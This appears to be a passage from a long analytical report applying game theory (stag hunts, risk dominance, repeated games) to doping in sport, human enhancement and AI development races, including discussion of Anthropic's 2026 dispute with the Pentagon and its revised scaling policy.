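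Doping is harder to prevent when more athletes compete. With two athletes, a clean contest is stable if doping costs more than half the prize, but with ten, the cost must exceed nine tenths of it. This is because an athlete in a clean field of ten has only a one-in-ten chance of winning, and so gains more by doping to make victory certain. If the prize is 100 and the cost of doping, K, is 30, three of the ten will dope and expect about 3 each, while the other seven expect nothing. If all ten stayed clean, each would expect 10.

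### Fair-play norms

An athlete who dislikes cheating under any circumstances has a higher K. Leadbetter doubts that this dislike would often outweigh an Olympic gold medal. *The Performance-Enhancing Drug Game Reconsidered* (Eber, 2008) added a norm of fair play to Haugen's game. In Leadbetter's account, an athlete who dopes against a clean rival feels guilt, g, and a clean athlete who faces a doped rival feels annoyance, a. With the same prize and costs as before, guilt of 25 and annoyance of 10 produce these payoffs.

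| Athlete 1's payoff | Athlete 2 stays clean | Athlete 2 dopes |
|---|---|---|
| **Athlete 1 stays clean** | 50 | −10 |
| **Athlete 1 dopes** | 45 | 20 |

Guilt has turned the prisoner's dilemma into a stag hunt. An athlete who expects a clean rival now does better by staying clean if g exceeds W/2 − K, which is 20 here, but one who expects a doped rival still does better by doping. Eber (2009), in *Doping and Fair Play*, calls such athletes "conditional cooperators".

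Both athletes prefer the clean outcome, but doping is risk-dominant. In a two-player game like this one, the risk-dominant choice is the better one for a player who thinks the rival is equally likely to make either choice. For such a player, staying clean has an average payoff of (50 − 10)/2 = 20, and doping has an average payoff of (45 + 20)/2 = 32.5. An athlete who dopes against a clean rival gets only 5 less than by staying clean, while one who stays clean against a doped rival gets 30 less than by doping.

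For the clean outcome to be risk-dominant, the payoffs require

g − a > W − 2K.

In the example, guilt would have to exceed annoyance by more than 40 for staying clean to be risk-dominant. Leadbetter expects annoyance to be the stronger feeling. If it is, doping is risk-dominant whenever it would have been the better choice in Haugen's original game. Annoyance at cheats therefore makes clean sport harder to achieve. Without it, an athlete would stay clean if at least 80 per cent sure that the rival would too, but with annoyance of 10 the athlete would have to be at least 86 per cent sure.

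According to Leadbetter, players in experiments on games of this type tend to settle on the risk-dominant outcome. In the RAND example, restraint becomes risk-dominant only when the shared catastrophe cost exceeds 36, twice the level at which restraint becomes stable.

Eber suggests that athletes could coordinate by talking beforehand and signing an anti-doping charter. Talk alone has the same weakness as it does between rival states, because even an athlete who plans to dope gains by persuading a rival to stay clean. A charter might do more if breaking a signed promise made athletes feel guiltier about doping.

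Leadbetter favours combining norms with sanctions. In the example, raising the fine from 100 to 250 increases K from 30 to 45. That wouldn't stop athletes without scruples, because doping still costs less than half the prize. But if both athletes feel the guilt and annoyance described above, doping is now worth 17.5 against an unpredictable rival, while staying clean is still worth 20. The clean outcome therefore becomes risk-dominant, and an athlete needs to be only 43 per cent sure that the rival will stay clean, down from 86 per cent.

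Professional cycling offers some evidence that norms can shift. Almost all leading riders doped before two large scandals, Festina and Puerto. Leadbetter attributes the later change mainly to culture, since riders still underestimated the health risks. But the scandals probably also made riders more afraid of getting caught, so it is hard to know how much of the change was ethical.

### Unequal athletes and sanctions by rank

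The athletes in Haugen's game have equal prospects. Berentsen (2002), in *The Economics of Doping*, studied a favourite and an underdog whose cost of doping includes a dislike of cheating. In some cases no pair of fixed choices is stable. If the favourite is clean, the underdog has a lot to gain by doping. The favourite then dopes to cancel the advantage, and the drug no longer helps the underdog enough to be worth taking. Once the underdog stops, the favourite can stop too, and the cycle starts again. In these cases, each athlete dopes with some probability in equilibrium.

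Suppose that the favourite wins 80 per cent of contests when neither athlete dopes, 90 per cent when only the favourite dopes and 30 per cent when only the underdog does. If doping costs 28 per cent of the prize, Berentsen's formulas imply that the favourite dopes 55 per cent of the time and the underdog 45 per cent. Although the favourite dopes more often than the underdog, the favourite's overall chance of winning falls from 80 to 73 per cent. Berentsen finds that the drug's availability never makes either athlete better off. Likewise, a leading AI developer that rushes may be defending a lead that would be more secure if nobody could rush.

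Berentsen also proposed making sanctions depend on where an athlete finishes, which the International Olympic Committee's rules did not allow. Unreliable tests were another problem under those rules, because a fine large enough to deter dopers could drive away clean athletes who feared a false accusation.

This invented example, which ignores disqualification, shows how rank can help. The prize is 100. Against a clean favourite, an underdog has a 10 per cent chance of winning clean and a 50 per cent chance by doping. The test catches half of dopers but also accuses a fifth of clean athletes.

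| | Everyone who tests positive pays | Only a winner who tests positive pays |
|---|---|---|
| Fine needed to deter the underdog | 133 | 174 |
| Clean underdog's expected winnings | 10 | 10 |
| Clean underdog's expected fine | 27 | 3.5 |

A clean underdog does better by not competing if everyone who tests positive is penalized, but competing can be worthwhile if only winners who test positive are penalized, because a clean underdog seldom wins. Berentsen finds that sanctions based on rank can keep a contest clean in cases where the Olympic rules cannot, and with fewer tests.

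Tan's liability for AI developers is also a sanction based on rank, since only the leader pays it. Berentsen's result adds a reason to prefer this liability to a flat fine if inspectors make mistakes, because small, careful developers would have less to fear from a false accusation.

### Disapproval that discourages testing

An ethical cost may also come from the people a player answers to, such as a sport's customers. *Nobody's Innocent* (2014) adds customers to a game between athletes, who decide whether to dope, and organisers, who decide whether to test them. It concludes that customers who desert a sport after a doping scandal weaken its incentive to stay clean, although they might be expected to strengthen it.

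If customers stay whatever happens, organisers want to catch dopers, and in the paper's example athletes dope 25 per cent of the time. If customers leave after a scandal, organisers lose more by catching a doper than by ignoring one, so they stop testing and athletes always dope. If customers try to infer how much doping goes on behind the scenes, the probability of doping falls only to about 59 per cent.

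A clean sport becomes possible if customers can see whether organisers tested seriously, though doping also remains a stable outcome. AI developers may also be tempted to avoid serious testing, since a firm whose customers would leave if it disclosed a dangerous flaw has a reason not to look for flaws. Publishing which safety tests the firm ran would be more useful than publishing only the failures.

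### The race to enhance people

Athletes can usually switch from last year's drug to this year's, but *Enhancement and Obsolescence* (Sparrow, 2015) considers human enhancements that would be harder to replace. Parents who enhance a child by selecting or altering an embryo cannot change that enhancement later. Brain implants might work only in young children, whose brains can still adapt to them, and surgery for one device may damage tissue that the next one needs. Many people might also be unable to afford the best enhancement twice.

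If these technologies improved as quickly as consumer electronics, people would have far greater abilities than those born a few years earlier. Sparrow estimates that people now spend perhaps 20 to 30 years near the height of their abilities relative to others. In his "enhanced rat race", that period would shrink to two or three years in their early twenties, after which they would keep falling behind for the rest of their lives.

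Suppose a year ahead of others is worth 10, and a year behind is worth −1 for an enhanced person and −2 for an unenhanced one. An enhanced person who is ahead for 3 years and behind for 40 ends up with 30 − 40 = −10. Someone who refuses enhancement while everyone else accepts it is behind for all 43 years and ends up with −86. Each person would therefore choose enhancement, although all would be better off if no one were enhanced and everyone stayed at zero. This is why Sparrow thinks it could be rational to want a general ban on some enhancements, even those that also have real benefits.

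The argument depends on progress staying rapid and never reaching a final breakthrough. If improvements took decades, each generation would keep its advantages long enough to accept being overtaken. If people could easily update their enhancements, nobody would have to become obsolete.

AI developers can replace their models, so the lifelong obsolescence Sparrow describes does not apply to them. Rapid succession still affects the value of coming first. A developer would gain little by rushing if rivals always caught up within months, but a lot if the first superintelligence gave its owner a permanent lead.

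Governments may apply radical enhancements to soldiers before anyone else. In *Enhancing Soldiers for Future Warfare*, Evans, Gross and Shandler (2025) surveyed 149 experts in fields such as military medicine, ethics and emerging technology. Each expert read eight randomly generated scenarios and judged whether each one described an enhancement and whether it was ethically acceptable. The scenarios varied in six ways, including the type of technology, its medical risks and its military purpose.

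The features that made something look like an enhancement mostly made it less acceptable. The experts classed nearly 85 per cent of scenarios with brain-computer interfaces as enhancements, compared with 41 per cent of those with fitness programmes. They found scenarios less ethically acceptable if they involved brain-computer interfaces, drugs, surgery, lethal skills or abilities beyond any human's, and more acceptable if they involved treating an injury. Reversibility hardly affected whether the experts called something an enhancement, but they were much more willing to accept procedures that doctors could undo.

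For race models, this suggests that the ethical cost can be highest where the military advantage is greatest. The US military's research agency, DARPA, has ruled out surgical brain implants for able-bodied personnel, so medical scruples can block a promising technology. But none of the six features concerned an adversary's actions, so the survey does not show whether the experts would keep their objections if a rival army were already enhancing its soldiers. Only 9 per cent of the experts lived in Asia, so their answers are also weak evidence of what Chinese officials would accept.

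### Scruples on one side

A scrupulous player may lose to an unscrupulous one, which is the case against relying on ethical costs. In the RAND example with a shared catastrophe cost of 10, suppose Developer 1 feels an ethical cost of 25 whenever it rushes and Developer 2 feels none. Developer 1's payoffs come first and include its ethical cost.

| Shared cost of 10 | Developer 2 restrains | Developer 2 rushes |
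|---|---|---|
| **Developer 1 restrains** | 70, 70 | 42, 78 |
| **Developer 1 rushes** | 53, 42 | 35, 60 |

Developer 1 restrains itself whatever its rival does, because a cost of 25 is greater than the 18 it could gain by rushing. Developer 2 rushes whatever its rival does, because 18 is greater than the shared cost of 10, so it wins 80 per cent of the time. If neither had scruples, both would rush, each would win half the time and each would expect 60. Developer 1 therefore loses 18 to its rival because of its scruples, and both still bear the full cost of a catastrophe.

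Neither a stronger conscience nor a fair-play norm of the kind Eber studied would change this outcome. If Developer 1 felt its ethical cost of 25 only when its rival held back, it would expect Developer 2 to rush and would rush too. Leadbetter makes the same point about athletes, arguing that one who feels little guilt will dope and that the other should then dope too, however guilty that athlete would have felt about cheating a clean rival.

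The result changes if the shared catastrophe cost is greater than 18. At 20, the payoffs are as follows.

| Shared cost of 20 | Developer 2 restrains | Developer 2 rushes |
|---|---|---|
| **Developer 1 restrains** | 70, 70 | 32, 68 |
| **Developer 1 rushes** | 43, 32 | 25, 50 |

Developer 1 still holds back whatever Developer 2 does. Developer 2 now does better by holding back too, because rushing would give it a payoff of 68 instead of 70. Mutual restraint is therefore the only stable outcome. Without Developer 1's ethical costs, the same game would be a stag hunt, and each side would have to be more than 90 per cent sure that the other would hold back before doing so itself. One side's ethical costs can therefore solve the problem of trust, as long as the other side knows about them and fears the catastrophe enough.

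One-sided scruples do the most good when developers fear a catastrophe enough to make restraint possible but distrust each other too much to hold back. When they fear it less, such scruples give the advantage to the least scrupulous developer. Developers that trust themselves more than their rivals may even feel an ethical cost for holding back.

Over time, scruples can also affect who competes. Leadbetter worries that young athletes who object most strongly to doping will choose other careers, leaving professional sport to those who object least. If careful researchers left AI companies for the same reason, the remaining staff would feel a smaller ethical cost, so each departure would make the decision to rush a little easier.

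### Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon

Anthropic accepted a large commercial risk in 2026 to keep an ethical limit. The US Department of Defense, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War, wanted AI companies to permit any lawful use of their models. Anthropic would not let its models be used for mass surveillance of Americans or for fully autonomous weapons, which choose and attack targets without a human. When the department threatened to punish the company, Amodei (2026) replied in *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War* that Anthropic could not "in good conscience" agree.

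President Trump and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth then designated Anthropic a risk to the military supply chain. They also told federal agencies to stop using its products and barred defence contractors from doing any business with it, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). The Defense Department cancelled its contracts with Anthropic and began removing the company's model, Claude, from its systems, as the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* records. Anthropic says the designation has cost it billions of dollars in lost business, though it has an interest in giving a high figure while it is suing.

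The courts have disagreed about whether the government acted lawfully. In August, Judge Rita Lin in San Francisco found that the government had illegally punished Anthropic for its criticism, according to ABC News' *Judge says Pentagon's measures against Anthropic were 'illegal and baseless'* (2026). She struck down one designation and blocked the wider bans on using Anthropic's products and doing business with the company. In September, an appeals court in Washington voted two to one to uphold a parallel designation under a different law, according to Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026).

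On October 13, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case. The court had not decided by November 20. Morse (2026) predicted that day, in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, that the court would probably agree, because it had reversed similar rulings in three major cases since 2018.

In this dispute, the outside body penalised restraint. Race models seldom include such a penalty, but it is easy to add. In the example above, Developer 1 restrains against a rushing rival because it would lose 18 by restraining and 25 by rushing. If a government added a penalty of 10 for restraint, Developer 1 would lose 28 by restraining, so it would rush too. A government that wants faster development can therefore overcome an ethical cost without persuading anyone that the ethics are wrong. Anthropic did not give way, which suggests that its managers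 attached a very high cost to agreeing, or expected the courts and the public to limit the damage.

OpenAI reached an agreement with the Pentagon within hours of the government's action against Anthropic. This looks like the one-sided example, in which scruples only change who wins. OpenAI's *Our agreement with the Department of War* describes a contract that allows "all lawful purposes", the kind of wording Anthropic had refused.

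But OpenAI also says it rules out mass domestic surveillance, directing autonomous weapons and certain high-stakes automated decisions, according to MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *Inside OpenAI’s Pentagon Deal and the Three Red Lines on Military AI*. The company runs the models on its own cloud systems, with software meant to detect violations, and claims its agreement has more guardrails than Anthropic's earlier one. If these limits hold, the Pentagon has replaced one supplier with another that has similar scruples but enforces them differently. If they fail, the dispute will fit the pessimistic example much better.

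Anthropic's refusal also concerned how customers could use its models, not how fast it would develop them. In the same statement, Amodei supported using AI to defeat autocratic adversaries and noted that Anthropic had been the first leading AI company to put its models on the government's classified networks. The case shows that a firm will risk a great deal for an ethical limit, but it is little evidence of whether a firm would slow development for one.

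### Where ethics and safety come apart

AI race models usually have a single scale from careless to careful, such as the safety level in Armstrong and colleagues' model. In these models, a modeller can include an ethical objection only by treating it as extra caution about accidents. Anthropic's two limits are examples of what this leaves out.

The company objected to fully autonomous weapons mainly on safety grounds. Amodei wrote that today's systems are not reliable enough, but that such weapons might one day be critical to national defence, and he offered to help the Pentagon improve them. His objection to mass surveillance was mainly about values. Greater reliability would not resolve that objection and might strengthen it, because AI that worked perfectly could assemble a detailed picture of anybody's life.

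Suppose that Developer 1's ethical cost of 25 consists of 15 for fear that the system is unreliable and 10 for principle. While both apply, the developer does not rush. If research makes the system reliable, the cost falls to 10, which is less than the gain of 18, so the developer rushes if its rival does. In a model with a single scale for safety, that research would appear as pure progress, even though it removed most of what kept the developer from doing something it still considers wrong.

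Safety and ethics can also have opposite effects on a product's value. A customer will usually pay more for a system that is less likely to fail, but may pay less for one that refuses certain tasks. The appeals court's majority treated Anthropic's ethical limits as a safety problem when it accepted Hegseth's concern about "overly constrained AI models shutting down unexpectedly" during military operations. If caution were measured on a single scale, the Pentagon and Anthropic would both appear to be asking for more safety.

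Fudenberg and Koh come closer to separating ethical costs from safety costs when they mention firms that care about society's losses, but in their model those losses come from a disaster. Mass surveillance, by contrast, does harm when the technology works as its operators intend, so a developer could eliminate every accident and still have the same reason to refuse to work on it.

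## Whether one side's restraint reduces the danger

Both the RAND model and Tan's model have two rivals, a prize for coming first and a catastrophe that would harm both players. In the RAND model, a large enough catastrophe can make restraint rational, but in Tan's model the size of the catastrophe has no effect on behaviour. The results differ because the models make different assumptions about what happens if one player holds back. Fear of a catastrophe gives a player a reason for restraint only if holding back makes the catastrophe less likely, which depends on what its rival is doing.

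### A rule for when to rush

A player's added risk is the increase in the chance of catastrophe caused by its own decision to rush, given what its rival does. The player rushes when

gain in the race > added risk × own loss + ethical cost + imposed penalty.

The gain from rushing is the amount it adds to a player's expected prize before any costs. The total danger affects the decision only through the risk that rushing adds. If a player faces a 50 per cent chance of catastrophe whatever it does, rushing adds no risk, so fear of catastrophe gives it no reason to slow down. A player that would raise the chance from 0 to 1 per cent by rushing does have a reason to slow down, even though the total risk is much lower.

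Suppose rushing gains a player 18, as in the RAND example, whatever the rival does. The chance of catastrophe is 2 per cent if both players restrain themselves, 10 per cent if one rushes and 12 per cent if both do. Against a restrained rival, rushing adds 8 percentage points of risk, so restraint is better if the player's loss from a catastrophe is above 18/0.08 = 225. Against a rushing rival, it adds only 2 points, so restraint is better only if the loss is above 18/0.02 = 900.

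| Loss in a catastrophe | Expected cost of rushing against a restrained rival | Expected cost of rushing against a rushing rival | Best choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 8 | 2 | Rush |
| 400 | 32 | 8 | Match the rival |
| 1,000 | 80 | 20 | Restrain |

If each player would lose less than 225, the game is a prisoner's dilemma. Between 225 and 900 it is a stag hunt, and above 900 each player restrains itself whatever it expects of the other. In the stag hunt, the more a player would lose, the less sure it needs to be that its rival will show restraint before doing so itself. It must be more than 67 per cent sure if it would lose 300, but only about 4 per cent sure if it would lose 800.

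### What a second racer adds

The upper threshold depends on how much the second racer adds to the danger from the first. In this table, only the chances of catastrophe vary, and the gain stays at 18.

| Chance of catastrophe if none, one or both rush | Restrain against a restrained rival if the loss is above | Restrain against a rushing rival if the loss is above |
|---|---|---|
| 2%, 10%, 10% | 225 | No amount is enough |
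| 2%, 10%, 12% | 225 | 900 |
| 2%, 10%, 18% | 225 | 225 |
| 2%, 6%, 12% | 450 | 300 |

If a second racer adds nothing to the danger, the upper threshold disappears and mutual rushing is always stable. If it adds as much as the first, the two thresholds coincide and trust no longer matters. The last row describes systems that are more dangerous in combination than apart. In that case, a player that would lose between 300 and 450 is in what game theorists call a game of chicken, rushing if its rival holds back and holding back if its rival rushes.

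Economists studied the same problem in airline security and computer networks before they applied it to AI. In *Interdependent Security*, Kunreuther and Heal (2003) asked whether firms would pay for protection when their risk also depends on what other firms do. Over a wide range of costs and risks, they found two equilibria, one in which every firm invests and one in which none does. In some cases, the incentive to invest approaches zero as the number of unprotected firms grows. Their companion paper, *You Only Die Once*, extends the analysis to threats that can happen only once.

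A catastrophe that ends the race is a threat of that kind. Suppose each rushing developer has an independent 10 per cent chance of causing it. Rushing adds 10 percentage points of risk if a developer has no rushing rivals, but only about 3.5 if it has ten, because there is already a 65 per cent chance that at least one of them will cause the catastrophe. If the gain from rushing is 18, the loss needed to justify restraint therefore rises from 180 to about 516.

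In the main model of *The AI Race is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, only the winner's AI can cause doom, so a country whose rival builds should build too. If the loser's AI can also cause doom, a possibility the author discusses in the comments, mutual pausing becomes the only equilibrium at high levels of risk. Suppose winning is worth 1, losing −1 and doom −9, and the two AIs fail independently. If an uncontrolled AI built by the loser always causes doom, the essay's payoffs imply that a country should pause even if its rival builds, provided each AI has more than an 11 per cent chance of escaping control. If the loser's uncontrolled AI causes doom only half the time, the threshold is 22 per cent.

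Danger can also discourage a second racer by making the prize less likely to survive. *Let's think about slowing down AI* (Grace, 2022) describes a game in which a player gives up 1 unit to build, a lone builder takes 10 from its rival, and each player loses 10 if doom occurs. A second builder adds no danger. With a 50 per cent chance of doom, each player does best by copying the other. But the payoffs imply that above 90 per cent, neither should build even if the other does. Building would protect a player's 10 units only if the world survived, and a chance below one in ten of keeping them isn't worth giving up 1.

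### Reconciling the RAND and Tan results

The RAND model fits the first row of the table above because a second rushing country adds nothing to the shared cost. Abraham and colleagues list this among the model's limitations and note that the game would change if two rushing countries made a catastrophe more likely than one did.

Tan's pre-emption threshold is the rule applied to a rival that is about to deploy anyway, so the state's added risk is zero. His survival threshold is for a rival that waits, where the added risk is the whole chance that the state's AI is unsafe.

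In the earlier example, the investment is 10, AI has an even chance of being safe, safe AI is worth 60, and each state loses 100 in a catastrophe. The leader's expected payoff is −30 and the follower's is −50. If both try to deploy, each expects −40, assuming that each has an even chance of being first and that the follower saves its investment.

| State 1's payoff | State 2 waits | State 2 deploys |
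|---|---|---|
| **State 1 waits** | 0 | −50 |
| **State 1 deploys** | −30 | −40 |

This is a stag hunt. As Tan concludes, a state that expects its rival to deploy should deploy too. But a state that expects its rival to wait gets 0 by waiting and −30 by deploying, so it should wait. Waiting is also the better response to a waiting rival throughout what Tan calls the suicide region, because deploying there has a negative value by definition. Where Tan finds premature deployment, mutual waiting would therefore also be stable if each state expected the other to wait. Tan and RAND describe different equilibria of much the same game.

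### Whether waiting is credible

Tan replies that once a race is under way, a rival's acceleration is "the default rather than a strategic choice to be deterred". A state that waits must also keep waiting as the AI improves and its growing value makes deployment more tempting.

The next table shows how confident a state must be in its rival's restraint for waiting to be the better option, assuming both states choose once and at the same time.

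| Value of the AI | Confidence needed if a catastrophe costs 100 | Confidence needed if it costs 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 60 | 25% | 2% |
| 100 | 67% | 4% |
| 119 | 98% | 5% |

The middle column supports Tan. An arrangement that requires little trust when the AI is worth 60 requires each state to be nearly certain that the other will wait when it is worth 119. Two states that foresee this may not trust each other even at 60. The right-hand column shows an effect that his comparison leaves out. If a state thinks there is even a small chance that its rival will wait, the size of the catastrophe matters again, and a tenfold increase in it makes waiting much easier to justify.

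Tan himself expects that if reliable monitoring showed a rival would be unable to deploy for a long time, the leader would ignore the competition and wait until deployment was worth its expected cost. His pessimism therefore depends on a forecast about the rival. That forecast may be right, but it has to be supported by evidence about how governments and companies behave, not by the cancellation of the shared cost.

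### Costs that do not depend on the rival

An ethical cost or penalty for rushing avoids this difficulty because a player incurs it in full even if its rush adds no danger. In the worked example, a player that would lose 400 in a catastrophe adds only 8 to its expected loss by rushing when its rival also rushes. An ethical cost of just over 10 would bring the total above the gain of 18 from rushing and make restraint the best choice whatever the rival did. Without an ethical cost, the loss from a catastrophe would have to rise from 400 to more than 900 to have the same effect.

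A penalty for causing the catastrophe falls between the two. Suppose a careful developer has a 1 per cent chance of causing it, and each of two rushing developers has a 6 per cent chance. If a developer's rival is rushing, rushing too raises the developer's own chance of causing the catastrophe by 5 percentage points, but raises the total chance of catastrophe by only 2. A penalty of 200 on whoever causes it therefore lowers the expected payoff from rushing by 10, while an extra shared loss of 200 lowers it by only 4.

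Anthropic had promised to reduce its own models' risks to acceptable levels whatever its competitors did, which resembled a cost on the act, but it has given up that commitment. Its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) now separates the measures the company plans to take regardless from those it recommends for the whole industry, and makes some commitments conditional on other developers doing the same. Anthropic argues that if one developer paused while others carried on without strong protections, the world could become "less safe", because the least careful developers would set the pace and the careful one would lose its ability to do safety research.

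Anthropic's argument here is about added risk. It claims that if its rivals are careless, carrying on could make the overall risk lower than stopping would. The claim may be true, but it favours the company's commercial interests, and any developer that considers itself more careful than the others can make it. Under the old commitment, Anthropic's restraint didn't depend on an estimate of what its rivals would do.

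### Restraint that makes the rival safer

One side's restraint can reduce the danger even against a determined racer if the restrained side spends the time it saves on safety work that the racer uses. In Grace's example, the opponent puts everything into speed. A player that puts everything into safety gives up a 50 per cent chance of winning, but half the value of its safety work carries over to the opponent. Although unsafe AI has only a 7 per cent chance of causing doom and a further 7 per cent chance of locking in a mediocre future, the player does best to invest everything in safety, because a safer victory for its opponent is worth more than an unsafe victory of its own.

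Amodei (2026) uses a similar argument in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* to explain why Anthropic exists. Competitors can adopt the safety methods it publishes, and they may copy its responsible practices to avoid losing recruits. Amodei says he asks new employees to tell the companies they turned down which of Anthropic's practices attracted them. He acknowledges that this influence is strongest when Anthropic leads, and that leading also accelerates the field.

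When one side shares its safety research, its own restraint becomes more worthwhile, but rushing also becomes less dangerous for its rival. In the worked example, if a restrained player's research lowers the risk from a lone racer from 10 to 7 per cent, rushing against a rushing rival adds 5 percentage points of risk instead of 2, because it means abandoning that research. The upper threshold therefore falls from 900 to 360. Rushing against a restrained rival also adds 5 points, down from 8, so the lower threshold rises from 225 to 360.

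### Pausing from behind

These calculations hold the rival's choice fixed. Another argument for restraint is that a player far behind could change the leader's choice by pausing first. If it is going to lose anyway, it would rather lose to a leader that has time to be careful. Its pause would remove the pressure on the leader, which could then slow down.

Suppose a distant laggard has a 5 per cent chance of winning if it races, and winning is worth 60 more than losing. Racing is then worth 3. If the leader would respond to the laggard's pause by cutting the risk of catastrophe from 10 to 6 per cent, the laggard should pause when it would lose more than 75 in a catastrophe. If the leader would carry on as before, the laggard would give up its small chance of winning without reducing the risk.

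The laggard's side of the argument has three conditions:

- It has almost no chance of overtaking the leader.
- It would much rather see the leader win than lose control of the future to an AI.
- Finishing second with an advanced AI of its own would bring it little benefit.

The leader must be able to confirm that the laggard has stopped, and must expect to stay ahead during its own pause. It must also think the extra time will make its AI safer by enough to justify the delay. If there are several laggards, all of them would have to pause.

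These conditions are hard to meet. Once the leader paused, the laggard might be tempted to restart, as in the "Subversion" outcome of Roussel and colleagues' model. Sudden progress could make it impossible to know who was bound to lose. The pause might also be too short, since it can last only as long as the leader feels secure. And if the leader raced further ahead to convince the laggard that it had lost, but the laggard kept going, the world would become more dangerous.

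Grace suggests that if fear of China is all that keeps the United States from slowing down, then China is well placed to propose that both countries slow down.

Lifland (2026) argues in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, written for the AI Futures Project, that the United States should pause AI research first to show China that it is serious, and then negotiate a joint slowdown. If China proved determined to race, the United States would resume as slowly as possible. He argues that making the risk very small would take many years, far longer than the American lead over China. Amodei considers a pause infeasible and undesirable, partly because he believes authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first. Both fear catastrophe, but they disagree about how China would respond and how much time safety requires.

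### Measuring added risk

Nobody can directly observe how much risk a developer adds by not holding back, because that requires comparing two futures and only one will happen. To estimate the added risk, it would help to know, among other things, how much later dangerous AI would arrive if one developer held back.

Lifland has estimated how much two steps by Anthropic would slow AI progress. The company delayed pretraining, the first large stage of building a model, by six weeks while its other research continued. His group's modelling suggests that this postpones dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days, though he thinks that is slightly too low. Anthropic also plans, as an experiment, to wait 14 days before using a new model for AI research. He estimates that doing so throughout the period of rapid progress would delay the full automation of AI research by about two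 weeks and of nearly all white-collar work by about four weeks.

A delay reduces risk only if someone uses it well, so its value also depends on how much safety research achieves per month. Amodei argues in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) that an extra year or two could greatly reduce the danger, because today's models finally give researchers something useful to study. In Gan's illustrative model, if a month of delay reduced the accumulated hazard by 0.083, two or three days would raise a 25 per cent chance of survival to about 25.2 per cent, and four weeks to about 27 per cent.

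It would also help to know whether different developers' systems fail for the same reasons and at the same time. Amodei reports that less severe incidents similar to the attack on Hugging Face have happened across the industry, including at Anthropic. This suggests the companies' methods share a weakness. But the incidents were separate, so each company running such systems probably adds some risk of its own.

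Researchers could measure how often competitors adopt published safety methods and how soon they match a leader's capabilities. It is harder to predict how rivals will respond to restraint, but Anthropic's six-week delay offers a small test. If competitors postpone their own training runs, the delay will have gained more time than Lifland's estimate for one company implies, but it may have gained none if they speed up to take advantage of it.

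## What rivals can see and how soon they can respond

In most of the models so far, each player chooses only once, so a player that rushes never faces a response. Real developers can change course every month. A country that would rush against a trusting rival might hold back if it expected the rival to notice and start rushing too. A catastrophe cost that is too small to restrain anyone in a single game can therefore restrain both sides in a repeated one, if each can see what the other is doing in time to respond.

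### The threat to rush forever

Abraham and colleagues extend the RAND model to an unlimited number of rounds. In each round, two countries choose whether to rush, and AGI arrives with a fixed probability. If it arrives, the game ends with the payoffs of the one-shot model. If it doesn't, each country collects an interim return on its partial progress and they choose again. Neither country knows which round will be the last. If both knew, and the game was a prisoner's dilemma, they would rush in the last round whatever had happened before. Restraint in the second-to-last round would then earn no reward, so they would rush in that round too, and so on back to the first.

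Suppose both countries hold back until one of them rushes, and then both rush until AGI arrives. Game theorists call this strategy a grim trigger. In the earlier example with a shared catastrophe cost of 10, mutual restraint is worth 70, rushing alone 78 and mutual rushing 60. Ignoring any returns before AGI arrives, a country that rushes first can expect 78 if AGI arrives before its rival responds and 60 if AGI arrives after the rival responds.

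| Chance that AGI arrives before the rival responds | Payoff from holding back | Payoff from rushing first |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 70 | 61.8 |
| 50% | 70 | 69 |
| 60% | 70 | 70.8 |
| 100% | 70 | 78 |

The last row is the one-shot game. If a is the chance in the left-hand column, the payoffs imply that holding back is better when

c > a(0.5 − x)(A − B).

This is the one-shot threshold multiplied by a. With a 10 per cent chance of arrival, the catastrophe cost needed for restraint falls from 18 to 1.8.

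A round lasts as long as it takes a country to notice that its rival has rushed and to respond. If AGI has a 5 per cent chance of arriving each month, restraint in the example survives if a round lasts less than about 16 months. If the chance is 20 per cent a month, the limit falls to less than four months. Abraham and colleagues keep the chance constant, but acknowledge it may rise as knowledge accumulates. If it does, the threat of a response gets weaker as AGI gets closer, unless countries get faster at detecting a breach.

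What countries earn before AGI arrives can strengthen or weaken the threat. If AGI has a 10 per cent chance of arriving each round, nine rounds pass on average before it does. If countries earn more in those rounds when both hold back than when both rush, mutual restraint is easier to sustain, and with a long enough wait this difference alone makes it stable. But if rushing earned a country just 1 more per round, whether or not its rival rushed too, a country that held back would give up 9 on average, and the threat would fail.

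### Two firms and a moving safety threshold

In Fudenberg and Koh's model, danger begins when the leading firm's capability exceeds safety knowledge. Each of the two firms chooses a speed between 0 (a complete pause) and 1 (a full rush) and can change it at any moment. Safety knowledge advances at a fixed speed, g, between 0 and 1. Firms are pacing when they advance at speed g, level with safety knowledge.

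A firm with capability A, facing a rival with capability B, earns profits at the rate

e^(αA − βB).

Here α measures how strongly a firm's own progress raises its profits, and β how strongly its rival's progress lowers them. α is larger than β, so both firms gain when they advance together.

Fudenberg and Koh summarise the danger as an "effective hazard", the constant risk per unit of time that would make a race starting from the safety threshold worth the same to the firms. What the firms do depends on how this hazard compares with two cutoffs:

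- **(1 − g)(α − β)** is the extra growth in profits that each firm gets if both rush instead of pacing.
- **(1 − g)α** is the growth that one firm gives up if it slows to speed g while its rival's speed stays the same.

With α = 2, β = 1 and g = 0.5, the cutoffs are 0.5 and 1. The unit of time is arbitrary. If it is ten years, two rushing firms' profits grow by about 10 per cent a year, and the cutoffs correspond to disaster risks of about 5 and 10 per cent a year. The table gives each firm's expected future profits, measured in years of current profit, if firms discount the future at 30 per cent a year (the rate in one of Fudenberg and Koh's examples).

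| Effective hazard | Risk per year | Both rush | Both pace | Stable outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 3% | 4.3 | 4.0 | Rushing |
| 0.9 | 9% | 3.4 | 4.0 | Rushing or pacing |
| 1.5 | 15% | 2.9 | 4.0 | Pacing |

Below the lower cutoff, the firms prefer racing to keeping a safe pace, and pacing forever is not a stable outcome. Between the cutoffs, both would rather pace, but neither can bring that about by slowing down on its own. In Fudenberg and Koh's example with a hazard of 0.9, a firm with a small lead would get 3.45 years of profit by rushing throughout. If it paced until its rival caught up and then went back to rushing, it would get 3.40. Above the upper cutoff, perpetual rushing is no longer stable, because a leader gains by slowing down for a while even if its rival never does.

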